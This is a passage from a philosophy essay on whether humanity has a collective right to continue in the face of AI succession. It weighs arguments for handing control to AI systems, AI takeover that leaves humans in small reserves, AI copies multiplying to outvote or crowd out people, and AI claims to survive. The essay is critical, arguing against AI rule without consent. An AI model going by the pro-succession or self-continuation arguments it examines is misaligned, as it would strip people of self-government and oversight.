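Humans might also live on comfortably while AI systems ran the world. An article from the research organisation Forethought argues for handing control to AI systems that think seriously about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It argues that such systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, much better at making decisions, and quick enough to cope with a period of very rapid AI progress. According to the article, this would be much better than keeping humans in control or fixing today's values in place.

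These are respectable reasons, since human governments have started many wars and neglected many diseases. But colonial governments often gave similar reasons, claiming to be more honest and competent than the people they ruled, and they may sometimes have been right about competence. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a people's lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying its independence. A people is entitled to govern itself even if outsiders would govern it better. If humanity has a right of this kind, the AI systems' better judgment is a reason to take their advice, but it doesn't entitle them to rule.

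Sutton would say that most people have little to lose, because, as he told Patel, ordinary citizens have hardly any influence over governments or nuclear weapons. That is true of each citizen separately. One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who loses her vote loses very little power over the result. But if everyone loses the vote, nobody can remove a bad government. The case fits Raz's conditions for a collective right well, because each person's stake is small and the joint stake is very large.

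The right would not stop people from delegating power, as long as they could take it back. They already let autopilots fly planes and central banks set interest rates, and they could let AI systems run hospitals or draft budgets. Tuvalu can leave its treaty with Australia at twelve months' notice, though it would lose something by doing so. A government that had let AI systems run its power stations and food supply for sixty years might be just as free in law to take back control, but have nobody left who knew how to run them. To keep that option, it would have to go on training people for jobs that machines did better. This would be expensive, but states also pay for armies that they hope never to use.

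People could also lose their resources through lawful, voluntary sales. A farmer might sell her land to a company run by AI systems because it offers ten times what any neighbour could pay. If every farmer does the same, people may end up without land to live from, although the human rights covenants prohibit depriving a people of its means of subsistence. Some peoples limit sales to prevent such losses. In Fiji, for example, indigenous groups own most of the land and may lease it but not sell it permanently. Humanity might need similar limits on selling land, water or energy to AI systems. These limits would restrict owners and could do harm if governments set them too early or too widely, so it would help to start with the resources people can't live without.

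If these protections failed and AI systems took over everything except a few territories where humans lived as they pleased, humanity would survive. Shiller proposes something like this when he says that a token number of people could remain in small communities for the sake of diversity. But humanity would then survive for the same reason as Raz's rare plant, because others found it useful or interesting, and the AI systems could close the territories once they had enough diversity. If people had a right to continue, their claim to survive would not depend on whether others found them useful or interesting.

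### A decline that everyone chooses

The most favourable case for Shiller is that humanity dwindles because people want small families. Suppose each generation is a third the size of the one before. Women would then have roughly 0.7 children each, when about 2.1 would keep the population steady. South Korea's rate was close to that in 2023, at 0.72, though it has risen slightly since. The table treats everyone alive today as a single generation and allows thirty years for each one that follows.

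| Generation | Years from now | People | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 8.2 billion | |
| 2nd | 60 | 911 million | Slightly fewer than in 1800 |
| 3rd | 90 | 304 million | About as many as in the year 1000 |
| 8th | 240 | 1.25 million | Tuvalu's share would be one or two people |
| 10th | 300 | 139,000 | About twenty people for each of today's seven thousand languages |
| 13th | 390 | 5,100 | About the top of the range for our ancestors' possible low point |
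| 16th | 480 | 191 | Less than half of the mountain village |
| 20th | 600 | 2 | |
| 21st | 630 | Fewer than 1 | |

Nobody seems to be wronged in the early generations. A world of 304 million people is not in danger and might be pleasant to live in. Couples in later generations don't behave differently, and the seven people of the nineteenth generation make the same sort of choice as the 8.2 billion did. As with Deaf communities, permissible choices together bring a group to an end, but here members of the group make almost all of those choices.

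If humanity itself has a claim to continue, as the corporate conception holds, somebody must be violating it, and both answers about who that is are hard to believe. The likeliest violators are the last few people who could have had children and didn't, but then the duty to have children for humanity's sake would fall most heavily on those who happened to be born last. Spreading the blame over all twenty generations would be less harsh on them, but it would mean that a couple in Seoul who stopped at one child in 2023 had already wronged humanity slightly.

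On the collective conception, we have to ask what the people of each generation want. Small peoples would face this question first. By the ninth generation there would probably be no Tuvaluans, although more than 400,000 human beings would still be alive. If the last Tuvaluans had chosen this freely, they would have no complaint. If they had wanted Tuvalu to continue but could not afford to raise children there, they might have a complaint against the governments and companies that had made family life so hard.

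Humanity is also less likely to decline to zero entirely by free choice than the table suggests. Suppose that 1 per cent of people, 82 million of them, value large families enough to keep their own numbers steady, and that their children grow up to feel the same. By the fifth generation they would outnumber everyone else, and humanity would never fall below 82 million. Children often leave their parents' way of life, so this is not a prediction. But if the population kept falling by two-thirds each generation for three hundred years, among people who were free to do otherwise, we should want to know why no group had kept its numbers steady. Perhaps nobody wanted to, or perhaps housing, work and entertainment had come to suit people without children because the AI systems that ran them could serve such people more easily.

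People would also need to be able to change their minds, which gets harder as their numbers fall. If the roughly 15,000 people of the twelfth generation decided to increase their population again, and every woman had three children, it would take about twelve generations to reach a million. They would need land, midwives and schools, and perhaps stored genetic material to avoid inbreeding. If their parents had not preserved these, or the AI systems had taken the land for other purposes, somebody would have wronged the twelfth generation by leaving it a decision it could no longer reverse.

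Someone could be wronged at almost any point in the table, but never just because a couple had few children. The wrong would be deceiving people, pressuring them, or removing the means of recovery while some people still wanted those means. If nobody did any of these things and the last two people were content, the collective claim would give no grounds for complaint. Frick could still say that the two had a reason to continue, though they wouldn't owe it to anyone to do so.

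### Could AI systems be members of humanity?

Successionists can also deny that humanity would end, because AI could continue it as an adopted son continues a family. Many peoples have survived by taking in outsiders. In the 1660s Jesuit missionaries reported that adopted captives made up most of the population of some Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) villages, which had lost many people to war and disease. The captives often took the names of the dead, learned the language and raised their children as Haudenosaunee.

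In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that building beings with both human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful. One of his reasons is that they could supply the "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after we die. Scheffler thinks much of what we value depends on this afterlife. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

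The argument is a good one against the view that a people is only a line of descent. It would be odd to accept that a Haudenosaunee village could continue through captives but insist that humanity could not continue through artificial beings of any possible kind. Finneron-Burns would insist on this, since she defines humanity as including human bodies. But her reason is a feeling of kinship, and people might come to feel kinship with artificial beings after living beside them for centuries.

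Adoption, though, requires that the existing members decide whom to admit and that the newcomers join a community that is still alive. The newcomers learn from it and quarrel with it, and their children grow up among its children. Capturing people to adopt them was a serious wrong, but it did bring them into such a community. A company that trains an AI system on human writing has not done this, and has at most passed on part of humanity's character. The company also has no authority to admit members on everyone's behalf. If Sutton is right that we have a choice, the choice belongs to people in general, and they have not made it.

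Making AI systems full members of humanity, with a vote each, would also pose a practical difficulty. Villagers who adopt thirty captives know roughly how many people their village will have next year, but an AI system could copy itself a million times overnight, and the copies might vote to stop admitting or raising any more human beings. People might therefore welcome AI systems as neighbours, or even as family, long before it was safe to give them an equal say in humanity's future.

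If humans and AI systems formed communities, and each generation freely endorsed the next, the death of the last biological human might not end the group. Panickssery's idea of acceptable change allows for something similar, though she was thinking of changes to humans and their descendants. But people alive today may want human grandchildren, not just successors of some kind. Redefining "humanity" to include AI wouldn't satisfy that interest, just as the survival of a family business would be little comfort to a couple who wanted a child.

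### Rival claims to survive

AI systems might also have claims to survive. A people that claims a right to exist must accept that similar groups have the same right. If that right rests on shared interests, and some AI systems come to have interests that matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why only humans could hold it.

What such a right would require depends on what is supposed to survive, as it does for human groups. An AI system stored on a disk and never switched on is rather like a language that exists only in an archive. Storage would be enough, at very little cost, if the system's only interest is in not being erased, but not if it has an interest in continuing to think and act. We don't know which interest AI systems will have, or whether they will have either, so it would be unwise to promise them storage or continued operation.

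When two groups each have a right to exist, those rights usually support coexistence. Two peoples living in one country, for example, may not destroy each other, and each has to accept less land and power than it would have alone. Humanity's claim therefore doesn't justify permanent dominance over AI systems that matter morally. That would need another argument, most likely one from safety, since it is reasonable not to give power to systems that might use it to kill people. The safety argument would justify precautions but not cruelty, and only while the danger lasts.

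If every copy of an AI system had an equal claim to resources, whoever owned the most computers could make enough copies to crowd out everyone else. States have tried something similar by moving their own civilians into territory they occupy, which the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids. A right to continue existing does not include a right to multiply without limit. The same applies to people, who could not demand every new source of energy for an ever larger human population.

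The hardest case would arise if humans and AI systems could not both survive, perhaps because the systems already existed and needed nearly all the energy on Earth. Each side would have a pro tanto claim, and the idea of a group right does not determine which should win. Anyone who had built the systems knowing that this would happen would have wronged both sides. It is therefore best to prevent such a conflict before anyone builds the systems, when refusing to create them violates nobody's rights.

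### Survival and the fear of being outnumbered

Appeals to a people's survival have an ugly history. The French writer Renaud Camus popularised the phrase "great replacement" in 2011 for his claim that elites were replacing Europeans with immigrants. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used it as the title of his manifesto. States have also used survival to justify controlling women. Romania banned most abortions in 1966 to raise its birth rate, and by common estimates about ten thousand women died after illegal ones. Given this history, people might well worry that others will misuse the argument that humanity has a right not to be replaced.

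Shiller's comparison between species and race strengthens the worry. Some warnings about AI succession sound much like nativists' claims that immigrants have more children, work for less and will soon run everything, and that the people who were there first should stay on top.

A right to survive is different from a right to remain the majority. French speakers have survived for four centuries in Canada and the United States, where they are a small minority of the combined population. A people that falls from 60 per cent of a country's population to 40 per cent still exists, and its members keep their votes, homes and language. To guarantee it a majority, the government would have to control who else could move there, have children or vote. After two military coups in 1987, Fiji adopted a constitution that reserved the office of prime minister and more than half the seats in the lower house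 for indigenous Fijians, at a time when about half the population was of Indian descent. Rules against selling land already gave indigenous Fijians strong protection. The new constitution also gave them control over their neighbours, which they did not need in order to survive.

Nativists also misdescribe what immigration does to a people, because immigrants' children often become members of it, as the children who now attend French schools in Quebec may. And immigrants already exist, so a government that expels them or denies them equal treatment harms people with lives and rights, whereas a company that decides not to build an AI system harms no AI system. People who oppose creating a successor to humanity are therefore not in the same position as nativists.

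The comparison becomes fairer once AI systems that matter morally are living among us. If humans then insisted on remaining the majority, or on owning most of the wealth, simply because they were human, they would make the nativist's mistake. They could still insist on not being wiped out, on governing their own affairs and on keeping enough land and energy to raise children. They could also ask for firm guarantees before letting themselves become a minority. Nativists ask for guarantees too, so it matters whether the danger is real. Immigrants do not threaten to end the people they join. People would have to judge whether AI systems threaten to end humanity from evidence about how those systems behave, not from what they are made of.
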